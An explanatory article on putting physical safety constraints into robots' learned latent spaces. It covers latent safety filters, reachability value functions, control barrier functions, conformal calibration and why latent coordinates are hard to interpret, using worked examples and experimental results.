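# Safety constraints in learned latent representations, and how interpretability limits them

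## Latent representations, safety constraints and safety filters

A latent representation is a list of numbers that a trained neural network produces by compressing a machine's sensor data. Many robots now act on such lists. One network turns a camera image into dozens or hundreds of numbers, and a second network uses them to choose the next movement. A safety constraint is a limit on what may happen in the physical world. For example, a robot arm must not knock over a glass, or a car must stay on the road. Roboticists do not yet know whether engineers can express such a limit in terms of the numbers so that it still protects the real glass. Much of the difficulty is that people can interpret little of what the numbers represent.

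### How a learned controller works

The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika et al., 2026) describes a robot's situation with a few symbols. The physical state x is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including the robot's position and speed and the positions of objects. The robot has no direct access to x. It receives an observation o, such as camera images and readings from its joints. An encoder, a trained neural network, maps the observation to the latent z. A policy, usually another trained network, maps the latent to an action a, such as a motor command. The action changes the physical state, the sensors produce a new observation, and the loop repeats.

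A single image often doesn't give an encoder enough information. A photograph of a rolling cart shows its position but not its speed, so many encoders also take in recent history. For example, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses encoders that take two consecutive camera images along with the robot's position and velocity.

The designer chooses the size of a latent, which has no fixed relation to the number of physical quantities in the scene. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) tests its method on a simulated car that has to steer around an obstacle. Three numbers fully describe the car, two for its position and one for its heading. The encoder took in the heading and a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels (49,152 numbers) and produced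 a latent of 544 numbers. For a real robot arm handling an open bag of sweets, the same team used a latent of 98,304 numbers. Mootz and colleagues used latents of 192 and 20 numbers on a single maze task.

An encoder and a policy are enough to act, and a world model adds a way to predict what an action would do without carrying it out. It consists of an encoder and a learned rule that predicts the next latent from the current latent and the action. Engineers train it on recordings of observations and actions, adjusting the network to reduce the difference between its predictions and what was recorded. For their car experiment, Nakamura and colleagues used 2,000 recorded drives with random steering. Once trained, the model can use each predicted latent as the starting point for the next prediction, a process researchers call imagination. Nakamura and colleagues stopped each run after 25 steps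 because longer ones risked drifting away from anything in the recordings.

### Failure, and the point of no return

Control theory expresses a constraint as a set of allowed states. The tutorial *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a small vehicle on a race track. The vehicle's state consists of its two position coordinates, heading, speed and rate of turn. A state is allowed if the position is inside the track, the speed is between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second, and the rate of turn is below 60 degrees per second in either direction. All other states form the failure set. A margin function, written ℓ(x), gives each state a number that is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. Engineers commonly use the distance to the failure set as the margin.

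A state can have a positive margin and still be unsafe. Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall, d is the gap in metres, and any gap under 10 centimetres counts as a failure, so that ℓ(x) = d − 0.1. If the brakes can slow the cart by at most 2 metres per second every second, it needs v²/4 metres to stop from speed v. At 2 metres per second and one metre from the wall, the cart has a margin of 0.9, but it needs the whole metre to stop, so no action can prevent failure. The unsafe set contains the failure set and all states from which failure is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the fundamental problem of safety-critical control as the fact that actions that break no constraint now can still lead to such states.

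For the cart, a short formula marks out the unsafe set:

V(x) = d − 0.1 − v²/4

This is the smallest margin the cart will pass through if it brakes as hard as it can from now on. It is negative exactly when the cart can no longer avoid the wall. Wang and colleagues give the general version, in which V(x) is the lowest margin along the way under the best possible future actions. Safety therefore depends on speed as well as distance. One metre from the wall, a cart moving at 2 metres per second cannot stop in time, while one moving at half a metre per second has plenty of room. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports that models trained on camera images had trouble recovering velocity at all, which is a problem for safety.

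Most tasks have no such formula. In another simulation by Nakamura and colleagues, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over. In one recorded sequence, the red blocks lay flat only at step 28, the last step, and only that step was in the failure set. The unsafe set, which the team computed with learned functions inside the world model, already included step 14, when the blocks began to tip. An alarm at step 28 would come too late to prevent the fall, while one at step 14 would give fourteen steps' more warning.

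### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action a policy proposes before it reaches the motors. Wang and colleagues divide the filter into a monitor that tests the action, a backup policy that can keep the system safe, and a rule for intervening. Because the filter does not depend on the policy's internal workings, Nakamura and colleagues could apply the same filter to a human operator, a well-trained policy and a badly trained one.

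The simplest filter lets the policy's action through while V stays above a threshold and switches to the backup policy when V drops to it. For the cart, the backup is full braking. Such a filter interferes as little as possible in principle, but Wang and colleagues warn that control can flip back and forth when the policy keeps pushing the system towards the boundary. Filters built on control barrier functions, which limit how fast a safety function may fall, instead search for the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the system safe, which makes the motion smoother.

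Timing complicates the switch because a computer checks only at intervals. Suppose it checks the cart every half second. When the cart is 2 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, V is 0.9 and the action passes. By the next check the cart is 1 metre from the wall and V is −0.1, so it is too late to intervene. Nakamura and colleagues address this by computing V for the state that the world model predicts after the proposed action. They also intervene early, when V reaches 0.4 in the block simulation and 0.3 on the real arm. In theory a threshold of zero would be enough, but practitioners add a buffer to cover numerical errors and delays.

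The other common design simulates a few steps before approving an action, and needs no formula for V. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a model runs forward from the present state under the policy until the next check, then continues under the backup policy. The filter approves the action only if the whole simulated path stays within the allowed states and ends somewhere the backup policy can hold the system indefinitely. For a cart, that means standing still. If the cart is two metres from the wall, half a second of rolling followed by full braking would end at the wall, so the filter rejects the action and the cart brakes at once. From 2.2 metres, the cart would stop 20 centimetres short, so the action passes. If the next proposal fails the test, the system can still follow the backup path simulated at the last check.

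This design checks only whether the backup would work and doesn't account for what the policy would have done next. Even if the policy was about to turn the cart safely away from the wall, the filter brakes because its backup can only brake. Kim, Menon and colleagues attribute many of the unnecessary interventions of such filters to this weakness. One method in their review, gatekeeper, reduces the problem by searching for the latest moment at which switching to the backup would still work.

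World models make it possible to run the simulation in latent space. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. The policy proposed 16 movements at a time. The world model predicted their effects, and a classifier estimated the probability of a spill for each predicted latent. If every probability was below a threshold, the arm carried out the first eight movements before the next check. Otherwise it held still.

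### Setting the threshold: conformal calibration

With an exact model and an exact V the threshold could be zero. With learned ones, somebody has to decide how much predicted danger is too much. Conformal calibration is a statistical method for setting the threshold from examples. It needs n unsafe cases that played no part in training, and a score for each case, where a higher score means more danger. The engineer chooses a level δ, the share of unsafe actions that may slip through. Mootz and colleagues state the rule in this form:

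k = ⌊δ(n + 1)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The k-th smallest of the n scores becomes the threshold, and the filter refuses every action that scores at or above it. With 99 held-out unsafe cases and a level of 5%, k is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the threshold is the fifth-smallest score.

The proof in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a new score drawn in the same way as the old ones is equally likely to take any rank among them. If one new unsafe case is added to the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the five lowest, which happens 5 times in 100. The proof holds even if the score is a poor one.

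At a 5% level, the method needs at least 19 unsafe examples. With 18, k is zero and the only filter that meets the level refuses everything. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, consider this low minimum the method's main attraction, since unsafe examples are expensive to collect and standard statistical bounds would need far more of them. They find that about 30 are enough in practice for a 5% level. Mootz and colleagues had 598 and chose a 2% level, which made the threshold the eleventh-smallest score.

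The guarantee covers only unsafe actions and does not limit how many safe ones the filter blocks. A filter that blocks everything satisfies it, and a poor score leads to more needless blocking without raising the error rate. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets and new cases. Luo and colleagues point out that this may reassure a single driver, who will rarely meet more than one dangerous situation, more than a company with a large fleet, because a warning system's failures can cluster.

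In the rice experiment on hardware, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy calibrated on 50 spills with a target of 12%, for which the rule sets the threshold at the sixth-lowest predicted probability of a spill. For the camera-only model, the threshold was 0.02, so the arm stopped whenever the predicted chance of a spill reached 2%. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, the arm spilled seven times, or 14%, which is consistent with the target given so few trials.

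All of this assumes exchangeability, meaning that new cases resemble the held-out calibration cases so closely that shuffling them together would make no difference. This assumption is hard to meet in robotics. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changed surroundings among the reasons that real use differs from the calibration data, and adds that successive moments in a robot's operation are correlated. Luo and colleagues partly address this correlation. Each new case only has to be exchangeable with the calibration set on its own, so several moments can come from one drive if the calibration examples come from separate drives. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) describes a problem this does not solve, in which the filter itself changes the data. The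 calibration cases come from one pattern of switching between policy and backup, but the finished filter switches in another pattern, so the system ends up in different states.

### Where a constraint can sit

The race-track constraint was easy to write down because each of the five numbers has a name, so a speed limit applies to the number that stands for speed. In a latent of 544 numbers, no one can tell which physical quantity a given number stands for, and this is what low interpretability means in this field. In *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025) attribute this to neural networks learning to spread each physical feature over many numbers. Speed, for example, may be spread across a hundred of them. Ordinary training also lacks identifiability, a guarantee that it recovers the true variables of the world.

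Engineers have three places left to put the constraint. They can add it to a finished latent by training the encoder and world model, freezing them, and then fitting a function of z to examples that people or simulators have labelled safe or unsafe. They can build it into the training of the latent, so that the labels affect what the encoder keeps. Mootz and colleagues also tried a separate encoder that learns from safety labels alone, which belongs in this second group even though the planner never uses its latent. Engineers can also keep the constraint outside the network, in metres and seconds, and have a shield check each action against an explicit model. A shield does not require anyone to read the latent, but it needs another source for the cart's gap and speed.

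## Writing a constraint into a latent space

Methods that add a constraint to an already learned latent space rely on people's ability to recognize events in a photograph, such as a glass having fallen over, because people cannot tell which numbers in a latent stand for speed.

### Learning from earlier successes

*LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) was an early example, for robots that learn a task by trial and error. It used an autoencoder, in which one network compresses each image to 32 numbers and another rebuilds the image from them. Two classifiers were then trained on those numbers. One estimated how likely a state was to break a constraint. The other estimated how likely it was that the robot had gone on to finish its task from that state on an earlier attempt. States that scored high on the second classifier made up the safe set, on the reasoning that a robot can stay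 safe by repeating what worked.

Before each movement, the robot used a learned model to predict where many candidate action sequences would lead in latent space. It discarded sequences that were likely to break a constraint on the way or to end outside the safe set, carried out the first action of the best one left, and planned again. In one simulated task, it had to push three blocks forward without letting them fall off the sides of the workspace. It succeeded in 65% of training runs and broke the constraint in 10.7%. When the team removed the safe set, it succeeded in 37%. A competing method broke the constraint in 3.3% of runs but finished the task less often, and Wilcox and colleagues suspect that it seldom got close enough to danger to break the constraint. On a physical surgical robot that guided a cable past an obstacle, their method broke constraints less often than its competitors,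 which never learned the task.

A safe set of this kind grows only when the robot succeeds, so it leaves out harmless states that the robot has not yet visited. To check an arbitrary policy, a filter must determine whether some sequence of actions can still avoid failure, which V measures.

### Latent safety filters

Control theorists compute V with a method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Engineers had mostly used it to avoid collisions, with a few state variables and hand-written equations of motion. Nakamura and colleagues moved the calculation into the latent space of a world model and called the result a latent safety filter.

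The team first trains the world model on recordings of mixed quality, including successes, random movements and unsafe demonstrations. The bad recordings matter because a model trained without any spills has little basis for predicting one. Next, a person labels each recorded image as safe or failed, which is much easier than estimating how close it is to failure. The encoder turns the labelled images into latents, and the team fits a classifier, the margin function ℓ(z), that gives safe latents a positive score and failed ones a negative score.

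The last step is to find V, which has to satisfy the following equation, where z′ is the latent that the world model predicts after action a:

V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) )

A state's value V is the lower of its own margin and the highest V it can reach in the next step. Suppose a block can stand, tip or lie flat, with margins of 2, 1 and −1, and a tipping block always falls. The flat block has a V of −1. The tipping block has a margin of 1, but every action leads to the flat state, so its V is min(1, −1) = −1. The robot can leave a standing block alone, so the standing block's V is 2. Repeating this calculation gives a negative V to every state from which the fall is unavoidable.

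For a system with three state variables, a computer can do this on a grid, which has a million points if each variable takes 100 values. At the same resolution, a grid over 544 latent numbers would need 100 to the power of 544 points. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, in which networks learn by trial and error, and run the trials in simulation inside the world model. One network learns to estimate V. A second learns to choose the action that keeps V highest, and later serves as the backup policy.

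Reinforcement learning needs a slightly altered equation:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min( ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) )

The discount factor γ, set a little below 1, makes the repeated calculation settle on a single answer, but it also makes distant failures count for less. If the margin is 1 in every unbroken state and −1 after a failure, a state from which failure is certain in n steps gets a value of 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ at 0.9, the value is positive when the failure is seven or more steps away, even though nothing can prevent it. At 0.995, the sign stays correct up to 138 steps.

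Nobody has to know what any latent number means. The labeler sees only images, and the networks take the whole latent vector as input. The method does assume that a failure shows up in the sensor data and that the encoder preserves the evidence of it, because, as Mootz and colleagues note, a filter on a latent can distinguish only what the encoder keeps.

### A car, some blocks and a bag of sweets

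Nakamura and colleagues began with the simulated car because its true state is only three numbers, which let them compute an exact V on a grid and compare the learned one with it. They used the F1 score, which combines the proportion of states passed by the filter that are actually safe with the proportion of safe states that it passes. A perfect filter scores 1. The latent filter scored about 0.98, almost the same as a filter trained in the same way on the car's true state. From 250 starting states, the latent filter's backup policy kept the car safe in 240 cases and the true-state filter's policy did so in 246.

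Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, later trained the same kind of filter for a similar car and found a wider gap. Across 250 starting states from which the car could certainly stay safe, the filter that worked from images kept it safe in 90.8%, and the filter that had the true state did so in 96.0%. Learning V by trial and error therefore fails in some cases even when the filter has the true state, and in more cases when it works from images.

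Nakamura and colleagues also trained a world model on recordings that contained no right turns, to examine how gaps in the data affect the filter. V is calculated by searching the model's predicted futures for escapes. If the car can get past the obstacle only by turning right, V depends on predictions about a maneuver missing from the training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn that latent filters may confidently classify unfamiliar, risky situations as safe.

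The block task is harder because the arm has to touch the red blocks to get at the green one. The policy had been penalised during training for toppling red blocks, but it still broke the constraint in 36% of runs. The latent filter reduced this to 20%. The filter was also safer than SQRL, a method that trains a policy to maximise reward while limiting the risk of failure. Nakamura and colleagues think the remaining failures happened because the world model sometimes mispredicted the result of an action, so the filter let an unsafe one through.

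In a hardware test, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. This constraint would be very hard to write as a formula, since it depends on how a soft bag folds and where the sweets inside roll. The filter cut the spill rate of a badly trained policy from 73.4% to 26.4%. When a person steered the arm by remote control, the filter overrode movements that would have tipped the bag. Without further training, it also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with changed backgrounds, but it failed with bags of M&M's. The team suspects that the transfer is due to DINOv2, the pretrained vision network that supplied the latent.

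### Control barrier functions and smooth corrections

All of these experiments used a filter that switches between the policy and the backup. On the bag task, a cautious backup that takes over completely may prevent the spill and also prevent the robot from ever lifting the bag. Control barrier functions allow smaller corrections. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, use the version for systems that act in steps. A function B of the state is a control barrier function if no failed state has a positive B and if some action always satisfies

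B(next state) ≥ α B(state)

for a fixed α between 0 and 1. B may shrink from step to step, but an action that meets the condition cannot take it from positive to negative. Among the actions that meet it, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy proposed. V can serve as B, because within the safe region the best available action never lowers it.

The cart rolling towards a wall shows the difference between a switching filter and a barrier filter. Suppose it is three metres away, moving at 2 metres per second, and a computer checks it every half second. Its V is 3 − 0.1 − 1 = 1.9. If it keeps rolling, V will still be positive at the next check, at 0.9, so a switching filter does nothing. At that next check, another half second of rolling would bring V to −0.1, so the filter brakes with full force. A barrier filter with α = 0.75 brakes at the first check. It requires V to be at least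 0.75 × 1.9 = 1.425 half a second later, and the gentlest braking that achieves this is about 0.93 metres per second squared, less than half of what the brakes can do.

This works because V, measured in metres, falls steadily as the cart approaches. Nothing about training a classifier on yes-or-no labels makes its output fall this way. Suppose it outputs 1 for every state with an unbroken constraint and −1 for every failure. At 2 metres per second, the cart's V is 1 at three metres, 1 at two metres and −1 at one metre. Rolling from three metres to two satisfies the barrier condition because V doesn't change. The barrier reacts only at the last check where the cart can still stop, so it loses most of its advantage over switching.

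Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues back this up with a theorem about steepness. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the most that its value can change per unit of distance between two points. For the discounted V they prove

L_V ≤ L_ℓ × max( 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γ L_f) )

where L_ℓ belongs to the margin and L_f measures how far one time step can drive two neighbouring states apart. If the margin is gentle, V has to be gentle too. The bound does not work in reverse, because a steep margin only allows a steep V and does not force one. The proof also requires γ L_f to be below 1. With the discount factor of 0.995 that the team used, one step may spread neighbouring states by no more than about half a percent. The team acknowledges that nothing guarantees this in a learned latent space, and treats the theorem as a reason to try smoother margins.

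LatentCBF makes two changes. The first is a gradient penalty, borrowed from the training of image generators. While the margin is trained to score safe latents above failed ones, the penalty keeps its slope close to a small target value along straight lines between safe and failed examples. The yes-or-no labels stay the same. In a car simulation, this cut the margin's largest jump within a single time step from 1.2 to 0.17, and the classifier remained about as accurate.

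The second change is to the value network's training examples. In the original method, these come mostly from the backup policy, which may never grasp the bag. A barrier filter has to evaluate the task policy's actions, such as dragging the bag along the table, and the training data contains hardly any of those. LatentCBF therefore draws half of the training runs from each policy. Without this change, the real arm's movements became erratic and the bag spilled in 20% of trials.

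In the car simulation, the task policy avoided collisions in 41% of runs without a filter and in all 100 runs with LatentCBF. LatentCBF's average correction was 45% smaller than that of a switching filter using the same value function. For a barrier built on an ordinary classifier, the same comparison gave a 13% reduction. These percentages somewhat overstate LatentCBF's advantage, because the switching filter with the smoother margin made larger corrections than the other switching filter. The average corrections of the two barriers were close, at 1.1 and 1.3, with a wide spread in both.

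The results on the real arm are clearer. The team deliberately trained a policy on both safe and unsafe ways of grasping the bag, then ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, ordinary classifier margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

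Every filter prevented spills, but only LatentCBF got more bags off the table than the unfiltered policy. From one starting position, the policy always spilled on its own but succeeded in all 20 trials with LatentCBF. From another, it still stalled 60% of the time with LatentCBF, whose corrections sometimes pushed the policy into situations unlike its training data. Sixty trials without a spill are compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%.

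The method is fast enough to be practical because the value network scores a latent and a candidate action together. The filter can score 7,600 candidates in about 10 milliseconds. When the world model had to predict each candidate's outcome first, scoring 30 candidates took 115 milliseconds, and 50 exceeded the computer's memory.

### Choosing the constraint after training

The labels in these methods fix the constraint before the robot starts work. If the owner later wants a different part of the table kept clear, somebody has to relabel images and retrain the filter. With AnySafe, the user instead supplies a picture of the outcome to avoid, such as sweets in the forbidden area. The encoder turns the picture into a latent z_c, and the margin measures how much the current latent z differs from it. The filter learns a value function V(z; z_c) by treating randomly chosen recorded images as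 the picture to avoid. Conformal calibration then sets how similar a state must be to the picture before it counts as a failure.

Two latents can be compared by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them as vectors. On the raw latents of the car's world model, a filter that used this measure passed 48% of the unsafe states as safe. Its F1 score was still 0.933, because safe states outnumbered unsafe ones by more than three to one. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a small network, the failure projector, that maps latents into a space where two latents are similar if they are close to the same failure. With the projector, the filter passed 8.2% of unsafe states, and its backup policy kept the car safe from 92.4% of starting states, compared with 83.6% without the projector.

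To train the projector, someone had to decide that "similar" meant "close in position" and then measure position, which weakens the idea that nobody has to name a physical quantity. The training targets came from the simulator's true positions for the car, and from the objects' pixel coordinates in 300 labelled recordings for a real arm sweeping chocolates across a table. The projector also discards whatever does not help with position, including the car's heading. When the filter received only the projected latents, its safe rate dropped to 50.4%, because whether a car can avoid an obstacle depends on its heading.

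Calibration let the AnySafe team adjust how cautious the filter was without retraining it. They recalibrated it for failure distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres from the forbidden position, and the average closest approach was 0.377, 0.477 and 0.569 metres, respectively. On the sweeping task, AnySafe kept the chocolates outside the chosen region in more than 98% of measurements. Three conventional latent filters, each trained for one region, missed a forbidden spot that lay between two of those regions. However, AnySafe can adapt only to images like those used to train its world model, and the paper leaves unfamiliar constraints to future work.

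Constraints would be more convenient to specify in words than in pictures. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) presents a filter trained to accept instructions such as "avoid the milk box". A pretrained robot model combines camera images, the instruction and the arm's position into one latent. In 50 simulated scenes, the arm had to move a block past objects, some of which were off limits. Adding the filter to the task policy cut collisions with forbidden objects from 76% of scenes to 46%, but also cut task success from 100% to 40%. A version with access to the true object positions collided just as often but finished the task in 60% of scenes, so misreading the images cannot explain all of the collisions.

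The filter did respond to the wording. The arm made contact in 26% of runs when the task policy steered it towards a forbidden object, and in 74% when the policy steered it towards a permitted one. With objects that the filter had not seen in training, contact with the forbidden one rose to 52%. Tabbara and colleagues had also hoped to avoid hand-written failure labels by asking vision-language models, which answer questions about images, whether a constraint was broken. The most accurate overall of the eleven they tried, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, caught 56.4% of failures, so the team used distances from the simulator instead.

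### Barriers inside a planner

A latent can also describe the robot's own posture. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) uses an autoencoder to compress a simulated arm's seven joint angles and three hand coordinates into seven numbers. A planner moves through this space in small steps, each of which decodes into a posture for the arm, until the decoded hand position is within 10 millimetres of the target. Earlier planners of this type avoided obstacles by adding a collision classifier's output as a penalty. Far from an obstacle, that output hardly changes, so it gives the planner no early signal. At the boundary, it changes so abruptly that the planner gets stuck.

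Ravula and Ramesh replaced the classifier with a learned barrier function B, trained to meet three conditions. B must be at least 1 for postures clear of the obstacle and at most −1 for postures that touch it. The third condition limits how far B may fall in one planning step, and the network learns it from steps that the planner took while ignoring obstacles. During planning, each step first heads straight for the target. If B would fall too far, the planner corrects the step by moving it in the direction in which B rises fastest. For example, if B is 1.0 and may fall by a fifth in one step, it must stay at or above 0.8. If the step lands where B is 0.5 and B rises by 1 for each unit of distance, the planner moves the latent by 0.3 in that direction.

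A separate geometry program checked each finished plan for collisions. With one fixed obstacle, the barrier planner succeeded in 75.6% of 500 scenarios, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 classifier settings. Success depended on how much a step could reduce B. When no decrease was allowed, the correction intervened in 91% of steps and success fell to 46.8%. When a step could reduce B to zero, the planner reached the target in 99% of scenarios but collided in 42%. With four possible obstacle positions, success rose to 83.8%, perhaps because the variety made the network learn a smoother barrier.

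With obstacles of random size and position, it fell to 33.0%, while the older classifier planner had reached 70.5% on random scenarios. Ravula and Ramesh trace much of the failure to the training steps. The planner often arrived in regions where B was already negative, and there the condition requires little improvement. If B is −0.5 and a step may change it by 5%, B only has to rise to −0.475. A barrier function is designed to keep a system inside the safe set and offers little help once the system is outside. Even with one fixed obstacle and the best setting, 18% of plans collided, partly because a step that satisfies the barrier in latent space can decode into a posture that touches the obstacle.

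*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) also enforces the constraint during planning, but it allows for errors in the learned constraint checker and the predicted dynamics. It uses conformal calibration to estimate how large these errors can be, and a plan must satisfy the checker on the latent with those errors taken into account. A certificate on the latent carries over to the physical system only under further conditions.

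### Safety in the robot's own representation

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues state that they cannot give formal safety guarantees because their method relies on learned latents, learned dynamics and reinforcement learning. On the project page for the original filter, Nakamura and colleagues write that the method "does not ensure safety in all cases" and show failures with the bag. The cameras could not see where the sweets lay inside it, so the filter occasionally let one or two fall out. The failures were more severe when the open end faced away from both cameras. Nakamura and colleagues therefore claim safety only within the robot's own representation of the world, which in these cases did not include the sweets that were about to fall.

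## Why the coordinates of a latent space are hard to read

Training rewards an encoder and its world model for accurate predictions, and many different latents allow equally accurate ones. Take a latent z and a learned rule f that predicts the next latent from z and an action a. Now transform z in any reversible way, for example by swapping two of its numbers, doubling one or mixing them all together. Call the transformation T and the result u. The rule

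u′ = T( f( T⁻¹(u), a ) )

predicts exactly as well as f. It turns u back into z, makes the same prediction and transforms the answer. If the model also draws images from its latents, a decoder that begins by undoing T will draw the same images. The recordings therefore give no reason to prefer z to u, and the random numbers that the network started from may decide which one an engineer gets.

Identifiability limits this freedom by guaranteeing that training on enough data recovers the true variables up to a known ambiguity. If only the order of the numbers is unknown, the ambiguity is nearly harmless, because an engineer can move one object at a time and see which number changes. An unknown rotation is a bigger problem, because every learned number may then be a mixture of all the true ones.

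### A speed limit in rotated coordinates

Suppose one training run happens to produce a readable latent with two numbers. The first, z1, is a cart's speed and the second, z2, is its position, both measured in standard deviations from their average. The safety rule is a speed limit, z1 ≤ 1. A second run produces a latent that differs from the first by a 45-degree rotation:

u1 = (z1 − z2)/√2

u2 = (z1 + z2)/√2

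Adding the two lines gives u1 + u2 = √2 × z1, so the speed limit becomes u1 + u2 ≤ √2. This is still a simple rule, but only someone who knows the rotation can write it down. An engineer who assumes that u1 is the speed and limits it to 1 gets a different rule. At the state (z1, z2) = (3, 2), u1 is about 0.71, so the engineer's rule allows a cart moving at three times the limit. The state (0.9, −1) is within the speed limit, but its u1 is about 1.34, so the rule rejects it.

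Rotating the coordinates doesn't change distances. The sum u1² + u2² always equals z1² + z2², which is 13 for the state (3, 2) in both versions. A rule about the state's distance from the origin, or about the distance between two states, therefore works in either version without changes. This helps AnySafe, which compares the current scene with a picture of the outcome to avoid. Rotation also preserves cosine similarity, but that measure worked poorly on AnySafe's raw latents. Real latents contain much besides the quantity in the rule, and they can stretch or bend that quantity as well as rotate it.

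### What training can recover

Unsupervised disentanglement means separating the factors behind a set of images, such as an object's colour, size and position, using only the images. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this is impossible without further assumptions. For any two or more independent factors, infinitely many transformations mix every factor into every latent number without changing the distribution of images. A method that uses only images therefore cannot distinguish the separated version from the mixed ones.

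The team also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven image collections. How well a model separated the factors depended more on its random starting values and training settings than on the method. Some models separated them well, but the researchers found no way to identify those models without the true factor labels, even when they reused settings that had worked on another collection.

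The theorem does not rule out methods that assume more about the world. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) treat an image as a list of pixel values, which shifts in some direction when one factor changes slightly. They prove that a network can recover the individual factors if different factors always shift the image at right angles to each other and every combination of factor values can occur, along with some technical conditions. They illustrate the second condition with a ball on a field. Its position can be described by its distances along the two sides, or by its distance and angle from the centre, and both descriptions meet the first condition. On a rectangular field, however, the ball can be further from the centre towards a corner than towards a side, so some pairs of distance and angle never occur. The second condition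 therefore favours the distances along the sides. A rule about the touchline is easy to write in those coordinates, but a rule about a circle around the centre is easier to write using distance and angle.

A second source of extra structure is time. LeJEPA is a method for training encoders without rebuilding images. It pulls the latents of related observations, such as neighbouring video frames, close together. Because an encoder could satisfy this by mapping every image to the same point, the method also requires the latents as a whole to follow a standard Gaussian distribution, a round cloud with a bell curve in every direction. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, analyse it in a world whose state x consists of independent Gaussian variables that drift from frame to frame:

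x′ = ρx + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

Here ρ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the present carries over. They prove that the encoder reaches the best possible training score exactly when

z = Qx

where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a mirror reflection. The proof compares how well different functions of the state persist between frames. If ρ is 0.9, a latent number that is a straight-line function of the state has a correlation of 0.9 with its value in the next frame. A purely quadratic function has a correlation of 0.81 and a purely cubic one 0.73. Any bending of the true variables therefore worsens the score, and only straight-line mixtures remain. Among those, the Gaussian requirement allows only rotations and reflections.

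Neither requirement can remove the rotation, because rotating the latents of both frames changes neither the distance between them nor the shape of a round cloud. Klindt and colleagues also show that rotation does not harm planning, provided that it leaves the cost of each plan unchanged. For example, a robot that tries to bring its latent close to the latent of a goal image finds the same plan in either set of coordinates. The speed limit z1 ≤ 1 depends on the choice of coordinates, so the planning theorem does not cover it.

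Klindt and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of worlds with independent variables and random drift, only a Gaussian one gives this guarantee. In artificial Gaussian worlds with up to 2,048 variables, a linear readout of the latent explained more than 99.9% of the variation in the true state. The team then trained an encoder on camera images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, the readout explained up to 95%. When they used 10,000 recorded episodes of a trained policy, the two joint angles never explained more than half of the variation in the latent. With frames one step apart, a linear readout recovered much of the first joint's angle and none of the second's.

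A trained policy repeats the movements that reach its goal, so recordings of it cover a narrow and uneven part of the possible states. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions. This is easy to do in a simulator, but a physical robot exploring this way near a staircase could fall.

### Actions and their effects

A safety filter needs more than the state, because it has to predict what each possible action would do. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extend the LeJEPA analysis to a world with actions:

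x′ = Ax + Ba + noise

The matrix A describes how the state changes on its own, and B describes what the action adds. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under two main conditions, training recovers the state and the effects of actions up to the same rotation.

One condition in the proof is that the least predictable direction of the state must be more predictable than the square of the most predictable one. Suppose the present state and action predict 90% of the variation in a cart's position but only 50% of the variation in the swing of its load. A curved function of the position can then be up to 81% predictable (0.9² = 0.81), so the proof no longer rules out that training keeps such a function instead of the swing. The condition is sufficient for recovery but may be stricter than necessary, since errors in the experiments shrank smoothly across the boundary.

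The other condition is that the recordings contain different actions in the same state. Suppose a cart's true speed follows v′ = v + a, and the recorded driver always brakes in proportion to speed, with a = −0.5v. Every recording then shows v′ = 0.5v. A model in which the cart halves its speed by itself, and braking does nothing, fits these recordings perfectly. A filter that relied on this model would approve a policy that never brakes.

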